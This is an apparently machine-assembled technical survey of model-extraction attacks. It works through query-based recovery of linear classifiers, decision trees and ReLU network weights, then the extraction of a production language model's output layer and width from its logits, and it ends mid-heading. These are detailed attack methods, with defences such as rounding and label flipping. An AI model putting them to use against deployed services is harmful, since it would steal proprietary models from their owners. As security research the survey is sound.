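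The attacker benefits from being able to query any input. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, a 2025 paper on learning linear classifiers from labels, distinguishes this access from a weaker kind, in which a learner can only request labels for points already sampled. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) explain in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that locating a boundary on a line to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε random examples but only log(1/ε) chosen ones. For ε = 0.001, that is roughly a thousand labels compared with ten.

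### How many bits an answer carries

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information. Distinguishing 1,000 possible positions of a crossing takes about 10 bits, and therefore at least 10 labels. A model with d features has d independent ratios to determine, so at that precision a classifier with 100 features requires about 1,000 labels, whatever the method. Repeated halving comes close to this limit because each label rules out half of the remaining interval.

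A confidence with 16 significant digits can carry about 53 bits of information. An exact real number, the idealised case, has no upper limit, which is why one answer could supply a complete equation. Rounding the confidence to five decimal places leaves 100,001 possible values, which carry at most 17 bits, and rounding to two places leaves at most 7 bits.

For the six logistic regressions that had needed 41 confidences on average, Tramèr and colleagues found that the Lowd–Meek attack needed about 2,050 labels on average and 5,650 at most. Both figures equal 50 labels per parameter, about the ratio one would expect. At Amazon's price, the average attack would still have cost about 20 cents.

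Attackers who can accept an approximate copy need fewer labels. In adaptive retraining, the attacker trains a model on the labels from some random queries, queries the points where this model is least certain, and trains again. After 827 queries on average, the copies agreed with the originals on more than 99% of tested inputs. Retraining did better than halving with small query budgets, but halving was more accurate with large ones. Retraining is closer to functional copying than to solving for the weights, though with a linear model the fitted weights end up roughly proportional to the true ones.

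Labels from a classifier with several classes take more queries to exploit. Each pair of classes can have its own boundary, and the Lowd–Meek method doesn't apply. Retraining used 100 queries per parameter to reach more than 99.9% agreement with the target model, which came to 26,000 queries on average and 65,000 for Digits. The Digits figure is 100 times the 650 queries used in the attack on Amazon's Digits model, and would have raised the bill from 7 cents to $6.50. An attacker also can't tell from labels whether a model is softmax or one-versus-rest. Both types choose the class with the highest score, so they return identical labels if their parameters are the same.

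### When halving is impossible

Halving works only on features that can take intermediate values. A spam filter that checks whether a message contains certain words has only Boolean features, which are either 0 or 1. Lowd and Meek prove that, for some linear classifiers with only Boolean features, even finding out whether a feature can ever affect the label is as hard as the subset-sum problem, which has no known fast general algorithm.

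Suppose all the weights are whole numbers except one, which is 0.5, and the filter blocks a message when its total exceeds 100. The feature with weight 0.5 can change the label only if the weights of the message's other features add up to exactly 100. The attacker must therefore find a subset of the other weights with that sum, and there may be none. If the filter reported confidences, the attacker could calculate the 0.5 weight from two messages that differ only in that feature.

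But a spammer needs only a message that gets through with few changes, not every weight. Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages and simulated a spammer who could add or disguise words from a 23,000-word dictionary. The typical attack took 261,000 queries against the first filter and 119,000 against the second, and found a message that needed at most 17% more changes than the best possible one. These figures exclude runs in which the spammer never found a pair of messages to start from, which were 16% of runs for the first filter and 28% for the second. With a list of only the 1,000 most common words, the typical query counts fell to 25,000 and 10,000.

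One-hot encoding on the server has a similar effect, since the attacker cannot submit a colour halfway between red and blue. The Lowd–Meek attack fails in this case, but Tramèr and colleagues found that adaptive retraining worked about as well as before on their linear models.

### Rounded confidences and random answers

A service can keep returning confidence scores but round them, as BigML already did to five decimal places. But rounding weakened extraction only at three decimal places or fewer.

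Rounding the confidences to two decimals has little effect because it changes the score, ln(p/(1 − p)), only slightly. Rounding changes p by at most 0.005, and near p = 0.5 the resulting error in the score is about four times as large, or about 0.02. In the three-query example, the rounded confidences are 0.27, 0.88 and 0.05. Solving with these gives w ≈ (2.99, −1.95) and b ≈ −0.99, already close to the true parameters.

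The error grows as p approaches 0 or 1. At p = 0.95, the same rounding can shift the score by about 0.1. At (3, 0), the true confidence of 0.9997 rounds to 1.00, for which the formula gives no finite score. Large inputs made rounding harmless with a linear model, but here they can increase the error, so the attacker does better to choose inputs near the boundary.

An attacker who can make more queries can also get around the rounding entirely. The reported value changes from 0.89 to 0.90 where p = 0.895 and the score is 2.143, and from 0.10 to 0.11 where the score is −2.143. The attacker can find both points along the first axis by repeated halving, as precisely as the inputs allow. The score changes by 4.286 between them and they are about 1.429 apart, so w₁ = 4.286/1.429 = 3. Rounding therefore forces the attacker to make more queries but hides none of the parameters, whereas removing confidences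 altogether hides their scale.

The results for decision trees were more mixed, because rounding makes it more likely that two leaves return the same confidence and the attack can't tell them apart. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding did not hinder extraction of two of the classification trees until the confidences had only two decimal places. Extraction of the others was already much worse at three or four. Rounding did not protect trees that predict a number, such as a medical bill, because every leaf gave a different prediction.

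A provider could instead return some wrong labels on purpose. Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimate that extracting most linear classifiers from labels costs $0.09 in Amazon queries with no defence, and $3.65 if the service flips answers at random, regardless of the input. Defences that use the query to decide which answers to change did better against methods that pick their inputs step by step, but failed against ordinary training on a fixed set of queries. Every label a service changes is also wrong for any honest customer who sends the same query.

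## Small neural networks with ReLU activations

Each answer from a linear model gives an equation in the same unknowns, the model's parameters. In a ReLU network, each neuron passes its value on for some inputs and returns zero for others, so no single linear equation holds for all inputs. But as long as no neuron switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear model. When a neuron switches, the slope of the output changes by an amount that depends on that neuron's weights. Attacks on ReLU networks find these switching points and measure the change in slope.

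### Regions and borders

A neuron is active where its value before the ReLU, t = w·x + b, is positive, and inactive elsewhere. Once we fix which neurons are active, each ReLU either leaves its value alone or replaces it with zero, so the network is a series of matrix multiplications and additions that combine into one linear function plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into regions, each with its own pattern of active neurons and its own constant slope.

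Neighbouring regions normally differ in the state of one neuron, and the border between them consists of the inputs where that neuron's t is zero. For a neuron in the first hidden layer (hidden layers lie between the input and output layers), the border is the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, like the decision boundary of a linear classifier. The weight vector is perpendicular to this hyperplane, so measuring the border's direction gives the weights up to scale. The borders of deeper neurons consist of flat pieces and bend wherever they cross the border of a neuron in an earlier layer.

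### A network with two kinks

With a single input, a border is just a point where the graph of the output has a kink. Take the network

f(x) = 2 · max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 3).

Its output is 0 up to x = 1, rises with slope 2 until x = 3, and then rises with slope 1. Suppose an attacker knows that the network has two hidden neurons but not their parameters, and sends three pairs of nearby queries:

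| Queries | Answers | Slope | Line through both points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.01 | 0 and 0 | 0 | y = 0 |
| 2.5 and 2.51 | 3 and 3.02 | 2 | y = 2x − 2 |
| 4.99 and 5 | 5.99 and 6 | 1 | y = x + 1 |

If there is exactly one kink between two neighbouring pairs, it lies where their lines cross. The lines y = 0 and y = 2x − 2 cross at x = 1, at a height of 0, and y = 2x − 2 and y = x + 1 cross at x = 3, at a height of 4. Querying x = 1 and x = 3 returns those heights, which confirms both kinks after eight queries. Without the middle pair, the attacker would have found that y = 0 and y = x + 1 cross at x = −1, outside the range, which means that the range contains more than one kink and must be split. Carlini and colleagues (2020) prefer this method to plain halving, which needs more queries for every extra bit of precision. They found that a range with several kinks rarely passes the test.

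The slope rises by 2 at the first kink and falls by 1 at the second. Each change combines a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, which cannot be separated because of the rescaling symmetry.

The kinks don't show which side each neuron is active on. Since max(0, t) = t + max(0, −t), replacing 2 · max(0, x − 1) with 2 · max(0, 1 − x) keeps the kink's size and position and changes the function only by the straight line 2x − 2. The four possible combinations of directions for the two neurons would give slopes of 0, −2, 1 and −1 to the left of both kinks. The attacker measured a slope of 0 there, so both neurons must be active to the right of their kinks.

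Occasionally queries can't settle the directions at all. If the second outgoing weight were −2 instead of −1, the network would be

2 · max(0, x − 1) − 2 · max(0, x − 3) = 2 · max(0, 1 − x) − 2 · max(0, 3 − x) + 4

for every x. Both neurons have changed direction, yet no output has changed. This is neither reordering nor positive rescaling. Carlini and colleagues came across extracted networks that matched the original's outputs almost perfectly but whose weights they couldn't align with the original's, and suspected that additional symmetries were the reason.

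### The attack with many inputs

The same method works with any number of features. Suppose one of the network's hidden neurons has weights (3, −2), a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of 4. The attacker searches for kinks along a random line through the input space and finds one at (1, 1), where the neuron's value is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0.

The attacker next estimates the gradient, the list of slopes along each feature, on both sides of the border. The attacker can do this with finite differences, by changing one feature slightly and dividing the change in output by the size of the step. Suppose the gradient is (5, 1) on one side and (17, −7) on the other. The other neurons contribute the same amount on both sides, so the difference, (12, −8), comes from this neuron alone and is 4 times its weights. The neuron's value is zero at (1, 1), so its bias on the same scale is −(12 − 8) = −4. The attacker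 has recovered (12, −8, −4), which equals the neuron's weights and bias, (3, −2, −1), up to scale.

Carlini and colleagues combine the two gradient estimates into one measurement to reduce rounding errors. For each feature, they step a small distance ε from the border in both directions, add the two outputs and subtract twice the output at the border. The linear terms cancel, and dividing by ε leaves 12 for the first feature and 8 for the second. This gives the sizes of the weights but not their signs, since a step in either direction crosses the same kink. Stepping along both features at once gives 12 − 8 = 4, so the two weights have opposite signs. For an image with 784 pixels, these measurements take about 3,100 queries per kink.

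One sign per neuron is still missing, because (3, −2, −1) and (−3, 2, 1) have the same border and produce the same change in slope. If the first hidden layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs, the attacker can usually compute an input change that affects only one neuron in that layer. Starting from the neuron's border, the output changes only if the input moves towards the active side, because the ReLU blocks the change on the other side. In a wider layer such an input change may not exist, and Carlini and colleagues had to try all 2ⁿ combinations of signs for a layer with n neurons.

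Once the attacker knows the signs, they can compute the first layer's output for any input, treat that output as the input to a network with one fewer layer, and repeat the process. The final layer has no ReLU, so it is a linear model that the attacker can solve with least squares.

### What changes in deeper layers

Beyond the first hidden layer, the attacker can't change a layer's inputs one at a time, and has to move the network's original input in random directions instead. The attacker uses the layers already recovered to compute how each move changes the target layer's inputs, then solves a system of linear equations for the weights.

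Many of these weights can't be measured at any one input, because about half the neurons in the previous layer are inactive and a weight multiplied by zero has no effect on the output. The attacker therefore has to combine results from several kinks of the same neuron. Suppose one kink gives (2, 4, ?, 6, ?) and another gives (1, 2, ?, ?, 5). The first two entries have the same ratio in both, which suggests that the kinks belong to the same neuron, so the attacker halves the first list and merges it with the second to get (1, 2, ?, 3, 5). The third entry has to come from another kink.

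The search also finds kinks from every layer, so Carlini and colleagues picked out those from the layer under attack by looking for repeated weights. Two kinks of the same neuron in that layer should give matching weights, whereas the researchers expected kinks from deeper layers to give unrelated vectors that appear only once.

Errors in the recovered weights grow with depth. In 64-bit arithmetic, measuring slopes gave the first layer's weights to within about 10⁻⁶ but the second layer's only to within 10⁻⁴, which could make the third layer impossible to recover. To prevent this, Carlini and colleagues used each recovered neuron to predict where more of its kinks should be, found the actual kinks nearby, and solved for the weights again from those positions. This typically reduced the relative error from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

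### From supplied gradients to 100,000 weights

The first successful attack of this kind didn't have to estimate gradients, because the API supplied them. Some services explain a prediction by showing how sensitive it is to each feature, which amounts to publishing the gradient. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* credits Milli and colleagues (2019) with showing that an attacker who has the gradients can copy a network with one hidden layer almost bit for bit. In the example above, the attacker could get (12, −8) by subtracting one explanation from another, which would take two queries regardless of the number of features.

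Jagielski and colleagues replaced the supplied gradients with finite differences, so their attack needed only ordinary outputs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) describes this attack as relying on leaked gradients, but both of Carlini's papers, which Jagielski co-wrote, contradict this. The attack was also limited to one hidden layer. Rolnick and Kording used the bends in the borders to extract deeper networks. Their theory covered many layers, and they implemented it for two.

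The 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues was far more precise than either. They compared the three methods on small networks, some of them trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the table, 784-128-1 means 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output:

| Network | Weights | Attack | Queries | Largest error in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | Jagielski and colleagues | 301,000 | 0.3 |
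| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | Carlini and colleagues | 602,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Jagielski and colleagues | 1.2 million | 0.3 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Carlini and colleagues | 3.0 million | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Rolnick and Kording | 4.2 million | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Carlini and colleagues | 66,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | Rolnick and Kording | 34 million | failed in ten attempts |
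| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | Carlini and colleagues | 140,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | Carlini and colleagues | 228,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | Carlini and colleagues | 371,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹² |

Extracting the network with 100,480 weights took less than an hour, and the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The attack used about 30 queries per weight, compared with one for a linear model, probably because each kink takes 3,100 queries and random search keeps finding neurons the attacker already has. If all 128 neurons were equally likely to turn up, finding every one would take roughly 700 kinks, or about 2.2 million queries.

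These results depend on conditions that favor the attacker, who knows the architecture, can submit any real numbers as inputs, including ones that don't form a valid image, and receives unprocessed outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that adding noise or returning only a label would easily break their attack.

The attacker must also be able to choose the inputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Blum and Rivest for the case where the attacker only has a fixed list of inputs and answers. Even deciding whether any network with three neurons fits the list is NP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known.

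### Finding the signs without trying them all

A layer of 256 neurons has about 10⁷⁷ possible combinations of signs, far too many to try. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found ways to determine the signs in polynomial time, so the work no longer doubles with each additional neuron.

The main technique, the neuron wiggle, starts at a kink of the target neuron. The attacker computes a small input change that affects this neuron as strongly as possible compared with the others in its layer. Computing this change doesn't require knowing the neuron's sign. The attacker then applies the change in both directions and compares how much the output moves. The ReLU lets the target's contribution through on the active side and blocks it on the inactive side.

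Suppose the target neuron contributes 5 to the change in output and the other neurons together contribute 2. The output changes by 7 when the input moves towards the active side and by 2 when it moves the other way, so the larger change identifies the active side. If the others contribute −3, the changes are 2 and 3, and the test picks the wrong side. The attacker therefore repeats the test at many kinks of the same neuron and takes a majority vote. Canales-Martínez and colleagues used 200 kinks per neuron, with three queries at each, plus the queries needed to find the kinks.

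They tested their methods on a network with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. It classifies the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 data set with 52% accuracy. For each of the first two hidden layers, they found all the signs by solving one system of equations, which took 257 queries and 16 seconds. A separate technique for the last hidden layer took about three minutes. Wiggling took about four minutes per neuron, but neurons can be processed in parallel, so they estimated that a computer with 256 cores could find every sign in about half an hour. In their wiggle tests, up to four neurons per layer initially got the wrong sign. The votes for these neurons were all close, and the researchers expected that testing more kinks would correct the errors.

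The experiments assumed that the attacker already had every neuron's weights up to sign. They therefore did not demonstrate a complete extraction of a network with 1.2 million weights, although the paper's abstract can give that impression.

### Corrections in 2025

Meeting that assumption turned out to be the harder part. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, report that earlier attacks could not in practice recover weights beyond the third hidden layer, except in one network that narrowed unusually sharply. They cite experiments by Foerster and colleagues, who attacked a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons for more than 36 hours without recovering the fourth layer. Foerster and colleagues also found that testing more kinks often didn't make a close vote clearer.

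Liu and colleagues trace the failure on deep networks to two problems. One is a shortage of independent equations. If only two neurons in an early layer are active at some input, every small change to that input reaches the later layers through those two neurons. The attacker then gets at most two independent equations, too few to determine a later neuron's weights on three active neurons in the layer before it. The same problem arises with a linear model when all permitted inputs lie in a subspace. In a network with eight layers of eight neurons, only about 6% of the fourth layer's kinks gave a system with a unique solution. Liu and colleagues made at least 90% of the kinks usable by finding the full set of possible solutions at each of two kinks and intersecting the sets.

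The other problem was that the repetition rule can fail. Kinks from a deeper layer can give matching weights if the neurons between that layer and the one under attack are in the same state at both kinks. The original method would then accept a neuron that isn't in the target layer. Liu and colleagues filter these neurons out with several tests, including checking whether a border bends somewhere that the layers recovered so far don't account for. Such errors are less common in wider networks. In a network with layers of 256 neurons, only 3 of 189 candidates for the fourth layer came from deeper layers, but the intersections became slow to compute.

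To recover the signs, they combined the neuron wiggle with the system of equations, using the clearest votes to help solve for the rest. On the CIFAR-10 architecture that Canales-Martínez and colleagues had used, wiggling alone got 15 signs wrong with a limit of a million kinks, while the combination got none wrong. This comparison again assumed the preceding layers were known.

The result was the first complete extraction of networks with eight hidden layers using only queries. Those networks were only eight neurons wide, so the MNIST network had fewer than 7,000 parameters. The attack recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's relative error was at most 0.00036 on 73% of the input space. Depth remains a serious obstacle even for attackers who have more than query access. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, had access to gradients, hidden values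 and some of the target's own parameters, yet recovered no neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic ReLU network. With Leaky ReLU, which outputs a fraction of a negative input instead of zero, they recovered 51 to 57 neurons in that layer. This fits the idea that the zeros hide the weights.

### When the network returns only a label

If the API returns only a label, an attacker can't measure the slopes directly, but the decision boundary still contains information about the neurons. Within a region, every score is linear in the input, so the boundary between two classes is flat there. It bends where it crosses a neuron's border. An attacker can locate points on the boundary by binary search, as with a linear classifier, and work out the direction of each flat piece from several nearby points. The attacker then uses the change of direction at a bend in place of the change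 in slope.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presents the first label-only attack aimed at functional equivalence for ReLU networks. In its experiments, the attack took at most several hours on one processor core for networks with up to 100,000 parameters. According to the paper, n + 1 suitable patterns of active neurons are enough to reveal all the parameters of a network with n neurons.

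Also in 2024, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues reported recovering a deeper layer in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. It was the fourth hidden layer of a sharply narrowing network, the exception that Liu and colleagues mention. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports complete label-only attacks on networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on images of digits and clothing. The attacks recovered every neuron except those that never or almost never switch on, and each copy agreed with the original on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. *Normal Alignment* (2026) uses the directions of the boundary's flat pieces to find the neurons' signs, and claims to find all of them in polynomial time.

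Other recent papers relax some of the remaining conditions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses attackers who don't know the network's layout, and *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends the approach to a variant of ReLU with a learned slope for negative values. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) reports defeating one of the defences proposed against extraction.

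### Why language models are out of reach

None of these attacks carries over to production language models. Carlini and colleagues give five reasons in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The first is that the attacks need to change an input by a tiny amount, which is impossible with text. A prompt can contain one token or another but nothing halfway between them, so an attacker can't use binary search to approach a border or measure a slope.

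Language models also commonly use smooth activation functions, which have no kinks to find. The models' outputs may still contain enough information to recover the weights. As Canales-Martínez and colleagues note, Fefferman proved in 1994 that the outputs of a network with smooth sigmoid activations determine its weights up to trivial symmetries. But an attack also needs an efficient way to compute the weights, which his theorem does not provide.

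Even a language model with ReLU activations would not be linear within a region, because its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, multiply quantities that both depend on the prompt, and its normalisation layers divide a vector by a measure of its size. Residual connections cause a different problem. They add a layer's input to its output, whereas the attacks peel off layers that receive only the previous layer's output.

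Size alone would make the method impractical for large language models. At 30 queries per weight, a model with 7 billion parameters would take 210 billion queries, or more than 600 years at ten queries per second. The actual number of queries could be much higher, because each weight is harder to recover in a deeper network.

Finally, APIs return too few digits. With the example neuron and a step of 0.001, the attacker has to measure a quantity of 0.012. If the API rounds to four decimal places, the measurement can be off by 0.0002, so the estimated change in slope could be anywhere from 11.8 to 12.2. Errors of one part in a million were already enough to endanger the extraction of the third layer. A larger step would reduce the rounding error but might cross another neuron's border. Many models also compute in 16-bit arithmetic, which keeps only about three significant digits at each step.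 Partly for this reason, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that the attacks don't apply even to its own 16-bit image networks.

All five obstacles apply to attacks that start at the input and work inwards. The last layer of a language model is a matrix with no activation function after it, and the attack that succeeded against production models in 2024 started there.

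## The output layer of a language model, given its full logits

The last layer of a language model is a linear model that takes the hidden vector as input and has v outputs. An attacker who knew the hidden vectors could recover W from h independent queries. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used this in 2021 to extract a private last layer from a model whose other layers were public. But in most commercial models the earlier layers are secret too, so the attacker knows only the prompts and the answers.

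In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues show that an API's answers alone reveal the width h, and W up to a symmetry. They first found the method in 2020. They explain it using a hypothetical API that returns all v logits for the next token. They knew of no production API that did this, but attackers can reconstruct the logits from more limited answers.

### Why the answers have rank h

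Suppose the attacker sends n prompts and writes the logits for each as a column of a v × n matrix Q. The matching hidden vectors, which the attacker can't see, form an h × n matrix H. Each column of Q is W times the matching column of H, so Q = WH.

For example, let v = 4 and h = 2, and let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1):

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits (returned) |
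|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1, 0, −3) |

The third answer is 0.8 times the first minus 0.6 times the second. Any further answer would also be a combination of the first two, because the first two hidden vectors can be combined to give any vector with two entries. Q therefore has rank 2, which is the model's width, no matter how many prompts the attacker sends.

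In general, every column of Q is a combination of the h columns of W, so the rank of Q is at most h. It equals h under two assumptions:

- H has rank h, so the hidden vectors span all h dimensions. This takes at least h prompts.
- W has rank h, so none of its columns is a combination of the others.

Under the first assumption, combinations of the answers include every vector that W can produce. Under the second, those vectors form a space of exactly h dimensions, so Q has rank h. Carlini and colleagues consider both assumptions very likely to hold in practice. If either fails, the attacker underestimates the width.

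The attacker can use logits for slightly more than h tokens instead of the whole vocabulary, because dropping rows of Q leaves its rank unchanged unless the remaining rows of W happen to have a lower rank than the full matrix. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 5,000 tokens would normally be enough.

Logprobs work almost as well as logits. They differ from the logits by a constant that changes from prompt to prompt. This can add one dimension, so a matrix of logprobs has rank at most h + 1, as *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves. The attacker can remove the constant by subtracting each answer's average from its entries. The first answer above becomes (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −1.5), whether the API reported logits or logprobs. The rank is then h again, except in the unlikely case that some hidden vector would give every token the same non-zero logit.

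### The softmax bottleneck

Researchers knew about this low rank long before anyone used it in an attack. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) describes it as a limit on what a language model can express. In the example, the first token's logit is always the average of the second's and the fourth's, so the model can never rank the first token above both. The paper proves that if the matrix of true log-probabilities has rank above h + 1, the model must give wrong probabilities for at least one context, however well its developers train it.

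According to *Lost in Backpropagation*, a model of width 2 with a suitable W can identify the most likely next token and give its probability as precisely as desired. Models with widths in the thousands can therefore work well with much larger vocabularies despite this limit. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) describes the bottleneck as a property of essentially all modern large language models.

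They also found an approximate version of it in the probabilities of longer continuations, where the shape of W does not explain it. They could therefore write one prompt as a combination of unrelated or even nonsensical prompts, and generate a coherent continuation of the first by querying the model only on the others. This reproduces the model's behaviour without recovering any parameters.

### Finding the width despite rounding

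With exact logits, the singular values of the example's Q are about 7.9, 3.7 and 0, and the two non-zero values give h = 2. If the API returns −2.99 instead of −3 for the last logit of the third answer, the exact rank rises to 3, but the third singular value is only about 0.003, and the other two are still about 7.9 and 3.7. The first value is about twice the second, and the second is more than 1,200 times the third. The largest ratio of consecutive values is still that of the second to the third, so the numerical rank is 2.

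The attacker doesn't know h in advance and has to keep adding prompts until the singular values drop steeply. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. With 1,024 or 1,536 prompts there was no drop, because each new answer still added a dimension. With 2,560 or 3,072 prompts, the singular values fell sharply at around the 2,048th, and the rest were tiny.

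### From the width to the matrix

The answers also contain most of the information in W. Writing the first two answers of the example as columns gives a matrix with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). This matrix is W·G, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the secret hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1). Its entries differ from those of W, but the relationships between tokens are the same. In both matrices, the third row is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second.

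With real answers, it is more accurate to collect more than h of them and combine them using the SVD. This writes Q as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values. The attacker keeps only the h largest values and the matching columns of U and V. Since the columns of V are perpendicular and have length 1, VᵀV is the identity matrix. Apart from rounding errors,

UΣ = QV = W(HV) = W·G, where G = HV.

G is an h × h matrix, and it must be invertible because UΣ has rank h. The attacker can compute UΣ from the answers, but can't compute G because H is secret.

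The result also gives the hidden vectors, up to the same unknown matrix G. Each answer equals (W·G)(G⁻¹g(p)), so solving a linear system gives G⁻¹g(p). For the third prompt in the example, G⁻¹g(p) is (0.8, −0.6).

### Why no query can find W itself

Collecting more answers won't reveal the missing matrix G, because a symmetry in the model hides it. The simplest case is a transformer, the standard design for language models, without normalisation layers. It keeps a running vector of length h, which starts as a token's input embedding, a list of h learned numbers. Each block multiplies the running vector by one matrix to get its input, then multiplies its result by another matrix and adds it to the running vector. After the last block, the running vector is the hidden vector g(p).

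Take any invertible h × h matrix S. Multiply the input embeddings and everything the blocks add by S, which turns each running vector x into Sx. Then replace every reading matrix M with MS⁻¹. The blocks receive MS⁻¹Sx = Mx, exactly as before, and the final hidden vector is Sg(p). If WS⁻¹ also replaces W, the logits are

(WS⁻¹)(Sg(p)) = Wg(p).

The two models therefore give the same answer to every prompt, although their output matrices differ. In the example, let S have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The hidden vector (1, 2) becomes (3, 2), and the rows of W become (1, −1), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, −3), but the logits are still 1, 2, 3 and 0.

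Like the lower bound for linear models, this argument assumes that the weights could be any real numbers. But many production models are quantised, so they store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits. An attacker could search for the matrix that turns W·G into a table of permitted values. Carlini and colleagues note that this could in principle yield a nearly exact copy of W, but that the search problem is NP-hard in general. Particular cases might still be easy.

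### Why normalisation leaves only rotations

Almost all language models with public designs normalise the hidden vector just before multiplying it by W, and most also normalise the running vector before passing it to each block. The two common methods are RMSNorm, which rescales the vector to a fixed length, and LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries before rescaling. Both then multiply each entry by a learned scale. For this argument, the scales can be treated as part of the next matrix, so W here includes the last set.

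A general matrix S no longer works, because normalising Sx isn't the same as normalising x and then applying S. For example, let S double the first entry of a vector. Normalising (3, 4) to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), and S turns this into (1.2, 0.8). Applying S first gives (6, 4), which normalises to about (0.83, 0.55). The second result is the first divided by a number that depends on the original vector, so no fixed change to the next matrix can correct it.

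A rotation causes no such problem, because it doesn't change a vector's length. A quarter turn takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), which normalises to (−0.8, 0.6), and turning the normalised vector (0.6, 0.8) gives the same result. The earlier argument therefore still holds if S is a rotation or a reflection. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove the same symmetry and use it to compress models. They rotate the weights so that some directions carry little information, then delete those directions.

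LayerNorm slightly restricts the choice of rotation. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that subtracting the average treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from the others. If the LayerNorm layers stay in place, the rotation must leave that direction unchanged or reverse it. Ashkboos and colleagues remove the restriction by building the subtraction into neighbouring matrices, which turns the network into an equivalent one with RMSNorm.

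*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes another symmetry, which multiplies the running vector by a positive number. This symmetry adds no uncertainty about W, because RMSNorm removes the factor before the vector reaches the last layer.

Normalisation also limits the unavoidable ambiguity in W to a rotation or reflection. RMSNorm puts all the hidden vectors on a sphere, which W maps to an ellipsoid. Any alternative to W that produces the same logits must be paired with hidden vectors on a sphere of the same size. If the hidden vectors vary enough, only a rotation or reflection can map the original set to the alternative one. An attacker can in principle use the ellipsoid's shape to narrow G down to a rotation or reflection, but the known method is too slow for large models.

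Khilar (2026) tested this on a toy model of width 64 in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*. After being aligned with W using only a rotation, the recovered matrix matched it to within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. For a model of width h, an unknown G has h² free numbers, while an unknown rotation has h(h − 1)/2. At a width of 4,096, narrowing G to a rotation therefore reduces the free numbers from 16.8 million to 8.4 million.

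### Tests on six open models

Carlini and colleagues tested both parts of the attack on open models, whose true parameters they could check. To compare W·G with W, they used least squares to find the h × h matrix that best aligned them, then computed the root-mean-square difference between the entries. As a baseline, they report a difference of 0.02 between the actual weights and those of a randomly initialised model.

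| Model | True width | Recovered width | Error in W | Baseline ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 50 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 33 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 667 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 500 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 250 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 400 |

The recovered widths have a margin of ±1 for the GPT-2 and Pythia models and ±2 for the LLaMA models. The paper describes the baseline's error as more than 100 to 500 times the attack's error, but its own figures give ratios of only 50 and 33 for the two GPT-2 models.

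The alignment step doesn't explain the small errors. In LLaMA 7B, each column of W has 32,000 entries, and the fit can adjust only 4,096 numbers per column. Fitting a random matrix of the same shape would reduce the error by only about 7%.

Recovering W requires more accurate logits than recovering the width. Khilar added random noise to the toy model's logits, which had a typical size of about 1. With noise of 0.0001, the 64th singular value was about 24,800 times the 65th. With noise as large as the logits, it was only 2.6 times the 65th, but the method still returned a width of 64. The error in the recovered W grew roughly in proportion to the noise, from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.036.

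### Why GPT-2 Small looked narrower

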